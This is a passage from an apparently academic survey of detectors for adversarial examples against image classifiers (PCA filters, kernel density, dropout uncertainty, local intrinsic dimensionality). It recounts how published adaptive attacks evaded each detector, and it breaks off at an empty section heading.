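Feature matching worked very well against a generative classifier, which tries to model how each class produces its images. The classifier used three networks, four scores for each class and random sampling, and it rejected inputs with unusual class probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues first tried to minimise the rejection score directly, which was slow and did not work. They then noticed that the CIFAR-10 version took all its information from the features of an ordinary pretrained network. Matching those features to those of a natural image from another class succeeded every time, and the attack could ignore most of the classifier's later components.

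### Thirteen defences, attacked again

The generative classifier was one of thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied. All thirteen had appeared at major machine-learning conferences, and five could reject inputs. Almost no proposed defences had an adaptive evaluation in 2017, and about a third did in 2018. By 2020 the field had accepted that a defence needs one, and the designers of nearly all thirteen had run one. Tramèr and colleagues examined whether those evaluations were any good. They circumvented every defence using only well-known techniques. The designers of twelve of the defences replied and verified the results.

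The log-odds detector of Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) is an example of how a reasonable evaluation can miss an attack that works. The detector assumes that adversarial examples are fragile. It measures the lead of the predicted class y over each other class i, which is the difference between their logits, Z(x)_y − Z(x)ᵢ. Then it averages the same lead over many copies of the image with random noise added. If the noise shrinks the lead over any class by more than a threshold, the detector rejects the image.

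This catches standard attacks because noise reduces the lead much more on their images than on natural ones. To use invented numbers, suppose noise reduces a natural image's lead from 6 to 5.5, a drop of 0.5. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, so its image might have a lead of 0.1. Noise pushes the image back to its original class, and the lead becomes −5, a drop of 5.1. Projected gradient descent keeps raising the loss long after the label has changed, which makes the network far too confident in the wrong label. Its image might have a lead of 35, which noise cuts to 20. The wrong label survives, but the lead still drops by 15.

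Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann knew that their detector was random, so they tested it against projected gradient descent with averaging over the noise, which rarely succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues found no obvious warning sign in the evaluation and worked out the problem from the formula. Averaging makes the wrong label survive noise, but the attack still pushes the model toward extreme confidence, so that label starts with an abnormally large lead over the others. To evade the detector, an image needs a normal initial lead that noise reduces by a normal amount.

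They got the first property by copying a natural image, this time at the logits:

minimise ‖Z(x′) − Z(x_t)‖²,

where x_t is a clean image of another class. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, where the designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, this attack fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught 17% of the images. A more expensive version of the detector, which uses ten kinds of noise, caught only 10%. Each extra kind of noise is another chance to reject a clean image by mistake, so the defender has to loosen the thresholds to keep the false positive rate fixed. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the logit-matching objective over the noise, which supplied the second property. The classifier still failed every time, and the detector caught nothing. It rejected a larger share of clean images than of adversarial ones.

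Averaging over randomness (expectation over transformation, or EOT) therefore failed with one objective and succeeded completely with another. An evaluator who checked only that the designers had used EOT would have judged the detector robust.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran independently published a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019). They also proposed replacing the thresholds with a small network that takes both the clean and noisy logits as input, so that it can detect other irregularities. Both attacks leave open whether they would work against an adversarially trained classifier. Earlier work had found it hard to make such a classifier's logits match those of another class, and Tramèr and colleagues thought their attack would probably fail against one.

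A related detector, by Hu and colleagues (2019), applies two tests that seem impossible to pass together. It rejects an image if noise changes the prediction much, which catches images near the boundary, or if gradient descent needs too many steps to change the label, which catches images far from it. The designers tested it with a loss of four terms, two of them non-differentiable. Instead of a combined loss, Tramèr and colleagues made a high-confidence adversarial image and ran a binary search along the straight line between it and the original for a point that passed both tests. They moved the point closer to the boundary if it was too far away, and farther from the boundary if it was too sensitive to noise. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% with no detections.

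The successful attacks in the study were typically this simple. They had fewer parts than the ones the designers had tried, which makes it easier to tell why an attack is failing. Tramèr and colleagues doubt that a fixed tool can replace designing an attack for each defence. AutoAttack, the leading automated attack at the time, had been run on four of the same defences and only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely. Such tools also cannot be applied directly to many detectors. More generally, they argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust.

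One of the five rejecting defences partly held up. Yin, Kolouri and Rohde (2020) trained a separate detector for each class, using adversarial training so that each would reject perturbed images of the other classes. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks a label and only the detector for that label decides whether to accept the input. Their own adaptive attack was well motivated, but after fooling the classifier it raised the highest detector score among all the wrong classes, so it could waste its perturbation budget on a detector for a different label. For each wrong class in turn, Tramèr and colleagues fooled the classifier into choosing that class and raised only that class's detector score. At a 5% false positive rate, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. In a second version, where the detectors themselves choose the label, it fell from 55% to 37%, which is below what ordinary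 adversarial training achieves without a detector.

Tramèr and colleagues had to decide whether 11% and 37% reflected the strength of the defence or the weakness of their own attack. They doubled the number of attack steps to 200 and restarted the attack from ten random points, but accuracy fell by only one percentage point. The defence was also simple, with no component likely to interfere with the gradients. Maximising a detector's score without a distortion limit produced recognisable pictures of its class, as earlier work had found with other robust models. They therefore thought a much stronger attack was unlikely, but acknowledged that no experiment could rule one out.

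## Filters based on principal component analysis

Several early filters computed their scores using principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method that finds the directions in which a dataset varies most and least. Their designers expected adversarial changes to show up in the directions where natural images hardly vary. Such a simple score might seem safer than a neural network detector, which has adversarial examples of its own.

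### Principal components and whitening

Treat each training image as a vector of d pixel values and subtract the average image. The covariance matrix C is a d × d table in which each entry measures how two pixels vary together. PCA factors it as

C = U Λ Uᵀ.

The columns of U are d perpendicular unit vectors, called principal components. Λ holds the variance of the data along each component, λ₁ to λ_d, from largest to smallest. For photographs, the first components are broad patterns of light and dark, and the last are fine pixel-level textures. The coefficient of an image x on component i is uᵢᵀx, the amount of that pattern in the image. Together, the d coefficients determine the image exactly.

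Whitening divides each coefficient by the standard deviation of the data along its component:

zᵢ = uᵢᵀx / √λᵢ.

Every whitened coefficient then has a variance of 1 across the training set. Suppose the first component has a variance of 4 and the last has a variance of 0.01, so their standard deviations are 2 and 0.1. If an attacker moves an image by 0.2 along the first component, its whitened coefficient changes by only 0.1, which is well within ordinary variation. The same move along the last component changes its whitened coefficient by 2, or two standard deviations. A detector that uses the low-ranked components can therefore detect a change far too small to see.

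*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) explains, for a linear classifier with output wᵀx + b, why attacks can also be expected to use those components. For components to influence the output equally, their weights must be proportional to 1/√λᵢ, so a component that varies little needs a large weight. With the variances above, the weights would be 0.5, 1 and 10. The smallest change that flips the classifier's decision points along w, so with these weights almost 99% of its squared length lies along the last component.

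Bhagoji and colleagues checked this on MNIST with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates classes with flat boundaries. Many of the components with the least variance did have large weights. The main exception was the first component, which had the largest weight because it lines up with the difference between the class averages.

### The tail-variance detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel built their main detector on this effect. It whitens an image, keeps only the low-ranked coefficients, and computes their variance within the image. If the variance is too high, the detector rejects the image.

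| Dataset | Coefficients per image | Start of the tail | AUROC, fast gradient sign | AUROC, iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 700th | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2,500th | 100% | 92.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs) | 12,288 | 10,000th | 100% | 92.4% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade the detector themselves. They required the tail variance v of an adversarial image to stay within one standard deviation σ of the mean μ for clean images, by adding two terms to the attack's loss:

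−log(μ + σ − v) − log(v − μ + σ).

Each term grows without limit as v approaches one end of the allowed range, so the pair acts as a barrier that should keep the search inside the range. With it, the search produced no adversarial MNIST digits and failed on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. They did not try it on Tiny-ImageNet. They concluded that giving adversarial images a typical variance "appears difficult", but warned that future attacks might bypass the detector completely.

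On MNIST, the reported tail variance of every fast gradient sign image was more than 10 billion standard deviations above the clean mean. This result deserved more suspicion than it got, because hardly any real property of handwritten digits could be that consistent.

### The blank border of MNIST

Carlini and Wagner reproduced the MNIST result with their own attack. They averaged the absolute value of each coefficient over the natural training images and over adversarial examples made from the test images. The two averages differed greatly for the later components, though not for the leading ones, so the detector catches oblivious attacks on MNIST.

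The cause is that MNIST centers each digit in its frame, which leaves the pixels near the edge at zero in almost every image. The last 74 components are concentrated on these border pixels and contribute less than 10⁻³⁰ of the training variance. They also make up most of the tail that Hendrycks and Gimpel used, which starts at the 700th of 784 coefficients. On MNIST, the detector is therefore effectively a test for border pixels that aren't black. Whitening divides by the square root of those tiny variances, so an attack that turns a border pixel from black to very slightly grey makes the score extremely large.

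This probably also explains why the evasion failed. A single step that changes the border would push the variance past the barrier, where the logarithm is undefined and the search cannot return. The CIFAR-10 search may have had a milder version of this problem, since any clean image whose variance lies outside the allowed range starts on the wrong side of the barrier.

CIFAR-10 photographs fill the whole frame, and on them Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images. The attacks differed, which can explain the conflict with the AUROC of 92.8%. With the same step size, Hendrycks and Gimpel's unconstrained CIFAR-10 images had a mean L2 distortion of 0.43, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 0.169 on their network. A smaller change leaves less for the detector to find in the tail. Carlini and Wagner compared average coefficients and did not compute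 the detector's score for each image, so they give no detection rate. Their result still shows that the signal depends on the attack.

An attacker who knows about the detector can leave the tail alone. Let U_k hold the first k components. At each step, the attacker replaces the proposed change δ with its projection onto those components:

δ′ = U_k U_kᵀ δ.

Because the components are perpendicular, δ′ has no part along any component after the kth, so uᵢᵀ(x + δ′) = uᵢᵀx for every i > k. If the tail starts after k, the detector computes the same score for the adversarial image as for the original, and accepts it whenever it would have accepted the original. The attacker needs no gradient from the detector and doesn't have to tune a weight between fooling the classifier and evading the detector. Clipping pixels to their valid range can put a little back into the tail, so the attacker has to check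 the final image. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples this way, and the detector did not catch them. In their talk on the study, they say the attacker should change only the regions that normal images also use.

Adversarial digits that evade the detector do exist, although Hendrycks and Gimpel's search found none. Their sincere attempt was evidence only about the one loss function they used, though a reader would have taken zero successes as strong support for the detector. A failed attack by a defence's own designers should count for little unless they can explain why no other attack would do better.

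### Training on fewer components

An attacker who stays inside the leading components might still need a larger distortion. In the three-component example, a move of length 1 along w changes the linear classifier's output by about 10. If the attacker can use only the first two components, the best move of length 1 changes it by about 1.1, so the attack needs about nine times the distortion. A defender could try to force every attacker to use this larger distortion by training a classifier that ignores the other components.

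Bhagoji and colleagues' defence reduces each training image to its first k principal component coefficients, trains a new classifier on those, and reduces every later input in the same way. It does not reject any inputs. They claimed that adversarial images would lie further from the originals, not that attacks would fail, and they measured this against white-box attackers.

The gain was large for the linear SVM on MNIST. With 80 components, the L2 distortion needed to misclassify half the test set rose from 0.16 to 0.95, while accuracy on clean digits fell from 91.5% to 90.6%. Knowledge of the defence still mattered a good deal. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker who ignored it succeeded on 2% of digits, and one who attacked the whole system succeeded on almost 20%. (Without the defence, the figure was 99%.)

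Neural networks gained less. Bhagoji and colleagues ran an untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack on a small fully connected network. Reducing the input to 40 components raised the distortion needed for 90% misclassification from 1.5 to 2.16, a factor of 1.44. A softer variant, anti-whitening, keeps all the components but multiplies each by a power of its variance, so the classifier needs very large weights to use the low-variance ones. It did about as well, with slightly better accuracy on clean digits.

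Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence with the same kind of network and trained 26 versions, which kept between 9 and 784 principal components. Every version with more than 25 components reached at least 97% accuracy. The version with 25 components was the hardest to fool with targeted white-box attacks, which needed nearly three times as much distortion as they did against the version that kept all 784.

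Carlini and Wagner also compared the defended network with an ordinary convolutional network, the usual design for images, whose early layers process small patches of neighbouring pixels. Even without a defence, almost any such network took more distortion to fool than the best defended one, and was more accurate too, at 99.5%. Despite the threefold increase, the defence had improved a weak model without making it as good as the standard one. Evaluating a filter therefore requires comparing it with the undefended model an engineer would actually use, as well as with its own model with the filter switched off.

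That comparison changes two things at once, the architecture and the number of components. A convolutional network can't work directly on PCA coefficients, because a list of coefficients has no neighbouring pixels. So Carlini and Wagner took up a variant that Bhagoji and colleagues had described but not adopted. It reduces the image to its first K coefficients and immediately maps them back to pixels:

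x̂ = U_K U_Kᵀ x.

The result is a slightly blurred picture of the original size, and a convolutional network can train on it as usual. A network trained this way reached 99% accuracy with at least 25 components. It was no more robust than one trained on the original images.

With the architecture held fixed, removing the low-ranked components brought no benefit. Bhagoji and colleagues had earlier found that PCA gave only a marginal improvement on the convolutional network they tried, and they suspected that it removes local detail the network needs. Alternatively, convolutional networks may never rely heavily on the low-ranked components, so the argument from large weights, which holds well for linear classifiers, would apply only weakly to them. Neither group tested these explanations. The tail-variance detector is vulnerable under either one, because Carlini and Wagner's attacks on these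 models changed only the first K components, and for convolutional networks this required no extra distortion.

### A cascade on inner layers

Carlini and Wagner blamed part of the failure on working with raw pixels, since a linear method too simple to classify images is probably too simple to detect adversarial ones. Li and Li (2016) applied PCA to a network's activations instead in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*.

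Li and Li first built a tail score of their own. In an inner layer of a network that classifies everyday photographs, some adversarial images had coefficients 5 or 10 standard deviations from the mean on low-ranked components. A classifier built on this tail separated adversarial images from normal ones with over 99% accuracy. Li and Li dropped it because they reasoned that the tail contributes almost nothing to the network's output, so an attacker who knew of the defence could remove the extreme coefficients without spoiling the attack. They identified this weakness of tail scores by reasoning alone, before Carlini and Wagner published their attack.

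Adversarial activations also spread less widely than normal ones along the leading components, but this was visible only across a large sample. To get a sample from one image, Li and Li used the output of a convolutional layer, which is a stack of K filtered pictures and so has K numbers at each position. They treated the K numbers at each position as one draw from a distribution. For each of the K dimensions, they recorded the average absolute whitened coefficient, the minimum and maximum, and the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.

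A linear SVM for each layer then classifies the image using these statistics, and the SVMs form a cascade. The system accepts the image as soon as one SVM classifies it as normal, and rejects it only if every SVM flags it. Li and Li set the thresholds so that each stage flags 97% or 98% of the adversarial images that reach it. Five stages at 97% would therefore reject about 86% of adversarial images.

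The cascade was trained on adversarial images from L-BFGS, an early optimisation attack, and tested on new images from the same attack. On AlexNet, an older image classifier with five convolutional layers, its accuracy was 83.4% and its AUROC 90.7%. On the deeper VGG-16, its accuracy was about 90.7%. The AlexNet detector reached a higher AUROC, 98.2%, on a kind of image it had not been trained on, abstract patterns produced by an evolutionary algorithm that are meaningless to people but that the network labels with high confidence. These patterns are out-of-distribution inputs made to deceive the network, but they are not small changes to real photographs. Because the detector caught them more reliably than the adversarial examples it was trained on, good results on strange-looking inputs are a poor guide to results on adversarial examples.

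Carlini and Wagner retrained the detector on examples from their own attack, then tested it on new examples from the same attack that were not designed to evade the detector. On MNIST, the first stage caught 62% of adversarial examples and rejected 37% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, it caught 56% and rejected 40%. Rejecting 40% of all inputs at random would catch 40% of the attacks, so the detector was not far above chance.

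Carlini and Wagner also report false positive rates for the whole cascade of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10, but these need some care because they describe a cascade that rejects an image if *any* stage does, whereas Li and Li's rejects an image only if every stage does. Extra stages add false positives under the first rule but can only remove them under the second. The first-stage figures don't depend on the rule, so they are safer to quote. They are still damaging, because in Li and Li's design the later stages cannot catch an attack that the first stage has let through.

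Li and Li evaluated their detector only on larger photographs from ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner did not repeat that experiment, but they argued that classifiers for such images are even easier to attack.

Carlini and Wagner did not need a white-box attack to reject the detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and they report none. Li and Li's argument that one would be hard to build is doubtful. They argued that their statistics are not differentiable and that gradient-free methods cannot handle full-sized images. But a maximum or a percentile selects particular activations, and except at ties it has an ordinary gradient with respect to them. The stages' accept-or-continue decisions lack useful gradients, but an attacker can lower the SVM scores behind them instead. The cascade rule would also help the attacker, because an adversarial input has to look normal to only one stage.

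### Later PCA filters

*Efficient detection of adversarial images* (Yadav, Mundra and colleagues, 2020) still used the low-ranked components after these results, but differently. Its detector, PERT, adds random noise to an image's last 1,000 or so coefficients, converts the result back to pixels, and runs the classifier again. It does this up to 25 times and raises an alarm if the label ever changes. Natural images should keep their labels because those coefficients carry little information, while the noise should push an adversarial image close to the decision boundary back across it.

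On CIFAR-10, PERT with 25 noisy copies rejected 1.9% of clean images. It caught 100% of Carlini–Wagner examples and 95% of L-BFGS ones, but only 75% of those from fast gradient sign or projected gradient descent. As with the log-odds detector, this is probably because noise easily undoes Carlini–Wagner examples but not the more confident ones from projected gradient descent.

All four attacks target the classifier alone. Yadav and colleagues remark that PERT performs well against an attack that had broken a simple PCA defence, but Carlini and Wagner broke such defences by attacking the whole protected system. The 100% figure does not measure PERT's performance against that kind of attack. An informed attacker could start by raising κ, the attack's confidence setting, until the noise no longer changes the label. PERT's successor, APERT, is described as adaptive because it adjusts the number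 of noisy copies. On an even mix of clean images and projected gradient descent examples, this cut the average from 14.5 copies to 2.2, which saves computing time but has no bearing on adaptive attacks.

*Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (2019) takes the components from a single image instead of a training set. It summarises the image's use of its components in a pair of numbers, the (k,p) point, and trains a binary classifier on these points, which detected 93.36% of adversarial samples. The points separated clean from adversarial samples across several attacks and network architectures. Testing this range of cases is useful, but testing existing attacks doesn't replace testing one that tries to move the (k,p) point back to a normal position.

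*Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) claims white-box robustness for a different task. A one-class novelty detector learns a single class and decides whether a new input belongs to it, so the out-of-distribution detector is itself the model under attack. The paper argues that telling many classes apart takes detailed information, which heavy dimensionality reduction destroys, whereas recognising one class takes much less. A defender can therefore discard far more of the input, and the adversarial change with it. The proposed defence is fully differentiable at test time, which removes one common reason for attacks to fail and make a defence look stronger than it is. However, the evidence for its robustness comes from its own designers, and the result would not carry over to a filter in front of an ordinary classifier, where the paper considers dimensionality reduction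 a poor fit.

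## Filters based on kernel density and dropout uncertainty

Most PCA filters work on raw pixels, but Feinman and colleagues compute their two scores from the network itself. Kernel density measures how close an input's activations lie to those of training images in its predicted class. Dropout uncertainty measures how much the network's output varies when random parts of it are switched off. On MNIST, the two scores forced an informed attacker to use 80% to 86% more distortion, a far larger increase than with the detectors built from neural networks.

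### Density in the last hidden layer

Let φ(x) be the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the logits. Feinman and colleagues worked there because deep layers are thought to straighten out the curved surfaces on which each class lies, which makes plain distance more meaningful than it is between pixels. If the network assigns x to class t, and X_t is the set of training images of that class, the density score is

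K(x) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ² ), summed over every s in X_t.

Each training image contributes a number between 0 and 1, close to 1 if its activations nearly match those of x and close to 0 if they are far away. The detector rejects x if K(x) is below a threshold. The formula in Carlini and Wagner's paper omits the minus sign, so implementing it as printed would give the highest scores to the most distant inputs.

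Suppose the last hidden layer had only one unit, so that every image was a point on a line. Three training images of class A lie at 0, 1 and 2, three of class B lie at 6, 7 and 8, and the network outputs B for anything above 3. With σ = 1, a clean image of class B at 6.8 has a density of

(e^−0.64 + e^−0.04 + e^−1.44) / 3 ≈ 0.58.

An attacker moves an image of class A from 2 to 3.2, just far enough to change its label to B. The nearest B image is 2.8 away, and the density is only 0.00013, so almost any sensible threshold would reject the altered image.

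The detector has to measure density using the predicted class. The image at 3.2 would have a density of 0.08 under class A, about 600 times higher than under the predicted class, because it is still close to the class it came from. A detector that compared it with all the training images might accept it as a slightly unusual example of class A.

The bandwidth σ sets how far each training image's influence reaches. With σ = 0.1, a clean image at 6.5, halfway between two training images, would have a density of about 10⁻¹¹, and the detector would reject it. With σ = 10, the adversarial image would score 0.86 and the clean one at 6.8 would score 0.99, which leaves little room for a threshold. Feinman and colleagues suggest choosing the value that gives the training data the highest likelihood. The best bandwidth varies widely between datasets. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local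 Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) chose the bandwidth that detected attacks best, which was 3.79 for MNIST and 0.26 for CIFAR-10.

The density is also almost zero if the attacker pushes the image too far, for example to 15. To pass, the image has to land at around 6 to 8, where real images of class B lie. The formula allows this, but whether a small change to the pixels can achieve it depends on the network.

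### Uncertainty from dropout

Dropout is a training method that turns off a random selection of a network's units at each step, to reduce overfitting. Engineers normally disable it once training ends. Feinman and colleagues leave it on and run each image through the network T = 50 times, which gives 50 slightly different vectors of class probabilities, ŷ₁ to ŷ_T. With ȳ for their average, the uncertainty score is

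U(x) = (1/T) · Σ ŷᵢᵀŷᵢ − ȳᵀȳ.

U is the variance of each class's probability across the runs, summed over the classes. If a two-class network outputs (0.9, 0.1) every time, U is 0. If it outputs (0.9, 0.1) in half of the runs and (0.1, 0.9) in the other half, the first term is 0.82, the second is 0.5, and U is 0.32. The detector rejects inputs with a high U.

Feinman and colleagues based their dropout uncertainty measure on earlier work showing that a network with dropout approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions come with uncertainty estimates.

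A logistic regression combines the two scores. It first standardises them, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then computes

P(adversarial) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·u + c·d))),

where u is the standardised uncertainty, d is the standardised density, and training sets the weights a, b and c. Feinman and colleagues describe their method as oblivious to the attack algorithm. That is true of the two scores, but they trained the regression on adversarial examples from all the attacks they later tested. With only three weights to fit, it had little room to memorise the details of an attack.

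### What the first tests showed

Feinman and colleagues tested the combined detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They used four attacks. Besides fast gradient sign, these were:

- The basic iterative method, which repeats small fast gradient sign steps. Version A stops as soon as the label changes, and version B keeps going well past that point.
- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which repeatedly picks the pair of pixels that most favours the target class and changes both.
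- The L0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which tries to alter few pixels.

The detector had to separate adversarial images from both clean images and copies with a similar amount of random noise. Including the noisy copies is good practice because a detector that flags any disturbance would do badly on them. The AUROC figures were as follows.

| Dataset | Fast gradient sign | Iterative A | Iterative B | JSMA | Carlini–Wagner L0 | All attacks |
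|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.6% | 97.2% | 82.1% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.2% | 81.1% | 95.4% | 91.5% | 92.2% | 85.5% |
| SVHN | 89.0% | 82.1% | 99.9% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 90.2% |

Version B of the iterative attack shows why the detector needs both scores. On CIFAR-10, it raised the uncertainty of only 4% of images but lowered the density of 98.8%. The network's confidence in the wrong label was so high that turning off half the units in some layers hardly changed its output. Ma and colleagues later trained a detector on dropout uncertainty alone, using fast gradient sign examples. Its AUROC against version B was 2.65%, meaning it ranked nearly all of the attacks as more normal than the clean images. An attacker could therefore defeat the dropout score by making the wrong label robust to dropout, as version B happened to do.

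The attacks were also not very subtle. The Carlini–Wagner images for CIFAR-10 had a mean L2 distortion of 2.70, while the L2 version of the same attack needed only 0.169 on Carlini and Wagner's own network. An attack that minimises the number of altered pixels has to change each of them a lot, so detecting it is weak evidence that a filter can detect attacks that spread a much smaller change over the whole image.

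### Attacking the density score

Carlini and Wagner tested the two scores separately, using their L2 attack. On CIFAR-10, 80% of oblivious attacks raised the density score, which ruled it out as a filter for that dataset. Feinman and colleagues, however, had found that density fell for 92.4% of their L0 examples.

The change of attack may not fully explain this conflict. Ma and colleagues also used the L2 attack on CIFAR-10, with a different network, and got an AUROC of 91.35% from density. The conflict may also come from the network or the bandwidth, which Carlini and Wagner do not state. A defender cannot assume that a good result on one classifier will carry over to another.

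On MNIST the score did catch oblivious attacks, so Carlini and Wagner built an adaptive one. They added a penalty for low density to their usual objective:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + max(−log K(x′) − m, 0) ),

where m is the median of −log K over the training images. The penalty is zero once the adversarial image has a higher density than half of the training images, so the attack does not waste distortion on making it look any more typical.

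The logarithm is important for the search because the density itself gives gradient descent almost nothing to follow. In the one-dimensional example, moving the adversarial image slightly from 3.2 towards class B changes its density at a rate of only 0.0007 per unit of distance, while the logarithm of the density changes at a rate of 5.6. A designer who tested the detector by penalising K(x′) directly could easily conclude that it was robust.

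Carlini and Wagner searched in two phases. They first ran the ordinary attack, which usually produced an image that the detector rejected. They then started from that image and minimised the full objective, which let them use one value of c for fooling the classifier and another for evading the detector. The resulting images passed the filter at a mean distortion of 3.81, up from 2.05. To save time, they computed the density from only 100 randomly chosen training images. The attack still worked, which suggests that an attacker would not need the defender's full dataset.

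An increase of 86% is substantial, and at 3.81 people begin to notice the changes to the digits. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the detector being in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier on a network's features, since earlier work had found a very similar kind of classifier to be robust on MNIST. But on CIFAR-10, the score could not stop even the oblivious attack.

### Attacking the dropout score

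With a threshold of 0.02 on MNIST, the dropout score caught 96% of fast gradient sign and JSMA examples and rejected fewer than 1% of clean images. Against the oblivious Carlini–Wagner attack, it caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The higher rate on CIFAR-10 is unusual, since most of the detectors Carlini and Wagner studied were much weaker on that dataset.

Their first adaptive attack reused the combined function G that had beaten the separate detector network, with an extra "reject" output of

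(1 + U(x) − τ) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ,

where τ is the detector's threshold. The function describes the attacker's goal correctly, yet the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images, because U depends on badly scaled probabilities rather than logits.

Carlini and Wagner then dropped U from the objective altogether. A low U requires only that the network give nearly the same output whichever units are off. They sampled K fixed copies of the network, each with a different set of units turned off, and attacked all of them at once:

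ℓ′(x′) = Σⱼ ℓ_{Zⱼ}(x′), for j from 1 to K,

where Zⱼ is the logit function of the jth copy and ℓ is the standard loss. This is a case of averaging over randomness. If K is large enough and every copy outputs the target class, other random copies will very probably output it too, and U will be small. The attack succeeded 98% of the time.

It needed more distortion, though. On MNIST the mean rose from 2.05 to 3.68. On CIFAR-10 it rose to 1.1, which Carlini and Wagner describe as about five times the baseline. (It is 6.5 times the 0.169 they report for their main CIFAR-10 network, so the network with dropout may have had a higher baseline.)

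*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* describes dropout uncertainty as the only one of ten defences that its attacks did not completely break. A white-box attacker knows every parameter of the network but not which units dropout will switch off in the next run, so each run is like a new, unseen model. The adversarial image must transfer to all of these models, and transferable examples are harder to make. On CIFAR-10, they need about four times the distortion of ordinary adversarial examples, which accounts for most of the extra distortion needed to evade the detector.

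Withholding the parameters from the attacker as well added little protection. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on different data, attacked one, and tested the resulting images on the other. The images succeeded 90% of the time, or 98% when they increased the distortion by 15%. They considered this a success for the defence because it had made a white-box attack nearly as hard as an attack without access to the parameters.

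Dropout uncertainty still did not protect CIFAR-10, because people could not see the changes needed to evade it. These changes had an L2 distance of 1.1, which would shift each of an image's 3,072 values by about 5/255 if spread evenly, less than the 8/255 that experiments commonly allow. The defence also depends on adversarial examples transferring poorly between networks, but they transfer fairly well. Carlini and Wagner thought randomisation might work as a basis for detection if someone could eliminate transfer, and in 2017 they considered this the most promising direction for research. The defence also requires more computation, since they ran every input through the network 30 times.

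Feinman and colleagues recommended using both scores together, but Carlini and Wagner report no attack on the combination. An attacker could add the density penalty to the loss averaged over sampled networks. It is unknown how much distortion this would require on MNIST, where evading either score alone already requires a lot. On CIFAR-10, the density score would probably add little to the combined defense.

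### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues argued that density measures the wrong property. They constructed two points with the same kernel density, each with 50 nearby neighbours at the same average distance, but only one of the points lay among normal data. The points differed in how quickly the number of neighbours grew with distance.

That growth rate gives a kind of dimension. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, or 2², and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8, or 2³. If F(r) is the share of the data within distance r of a point, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of that point is the limit, as r shrinks to zero, of

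r · F′(r) / F(r).

When F(r) is proportional to rᵐ, this equals m. In practice, the detector estimates it from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) = −( (1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / r_k) )⁻¹.

A point has a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) when its nearest neighbours are all about equally far away. With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the LID estimate is 1.7, and with neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is 12.5. Unlike density, the estimate does not change if every distance is multiplied by ten.

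Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to have a high LID because an attack can change every pixel, and so can move an image off the low-dimensional surface where real images lie. Its neighbours should then come from more than one class's surface, and together they span more dimensions than any one of them. For each layer of the network, their detector compares the image's activations with those of 100 clean images and computes the LID, usually from 20 neighbours. A logistic regression combines the values from all the layers. Against the L2 Carlini–Wagner attack, the AUROC figures were:

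| Dataset | Density | Dropout | Density and dropout | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.2% | 71.3% | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 93.8% | 98.9% |
| SVHN | 87.4% | 87.1% | 90.7% | 97.6% |

Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, adding a term to the Carlini–Wagner objective that penalised a high LID. The attack failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images against a detector that used a single layer, and it always failed against the full detector. They concluded that including LID in the attacker's objective did not make detection harder.

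Athalye, Carlini and Wagner drew the opposite conclusion from these numbers in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The attack had no limit on distortion, so a failure rate near 100% meant that the search was stuck. The LID formula is differentiable, but they traced the problem to its gradient, which only shows how to change the distances to the image's current nearest neighbours. As the image moves, other images become its neighbours, and the direction is no longer right.

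A simpler attack was enough, so they did not repair the adaptive one. They generated high-confidence adversarial examples against the classifier alone, ignoring the detector. With perturbations limited to an L∞ norm of 0.015, about half the common limit, classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the adversarial images, compared with 98% of unmodified images. This oblivious attack therefore succeeded against both the classifier and the detector about 95% of the time.

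The original tests missed this because they ran each attack at its default settings, where the Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary. Ma and colleagues had acknowledged this and left attack confidence to future work. They also told Athalye and his co-authors that they meant LID as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence. But a high LID now seems to be a by-product of certain attacks, which also weakens the case for using it to describe adversarial examples.

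Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, also varied the attack's confidence, and found a second weakness in LID, which was ineffective on adversarial examples made against a different network. *Learning To Characterize Adversarial Subspaces* (2019) reports that a later white-box attack, which moved images towards a clean image of another class in feature space, fooled an LID detector up to 72% of the time. This figure comes from researchers who were proposing a rival detector, which the same attack fooled only 16% of the time.

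### Later versions of these scores

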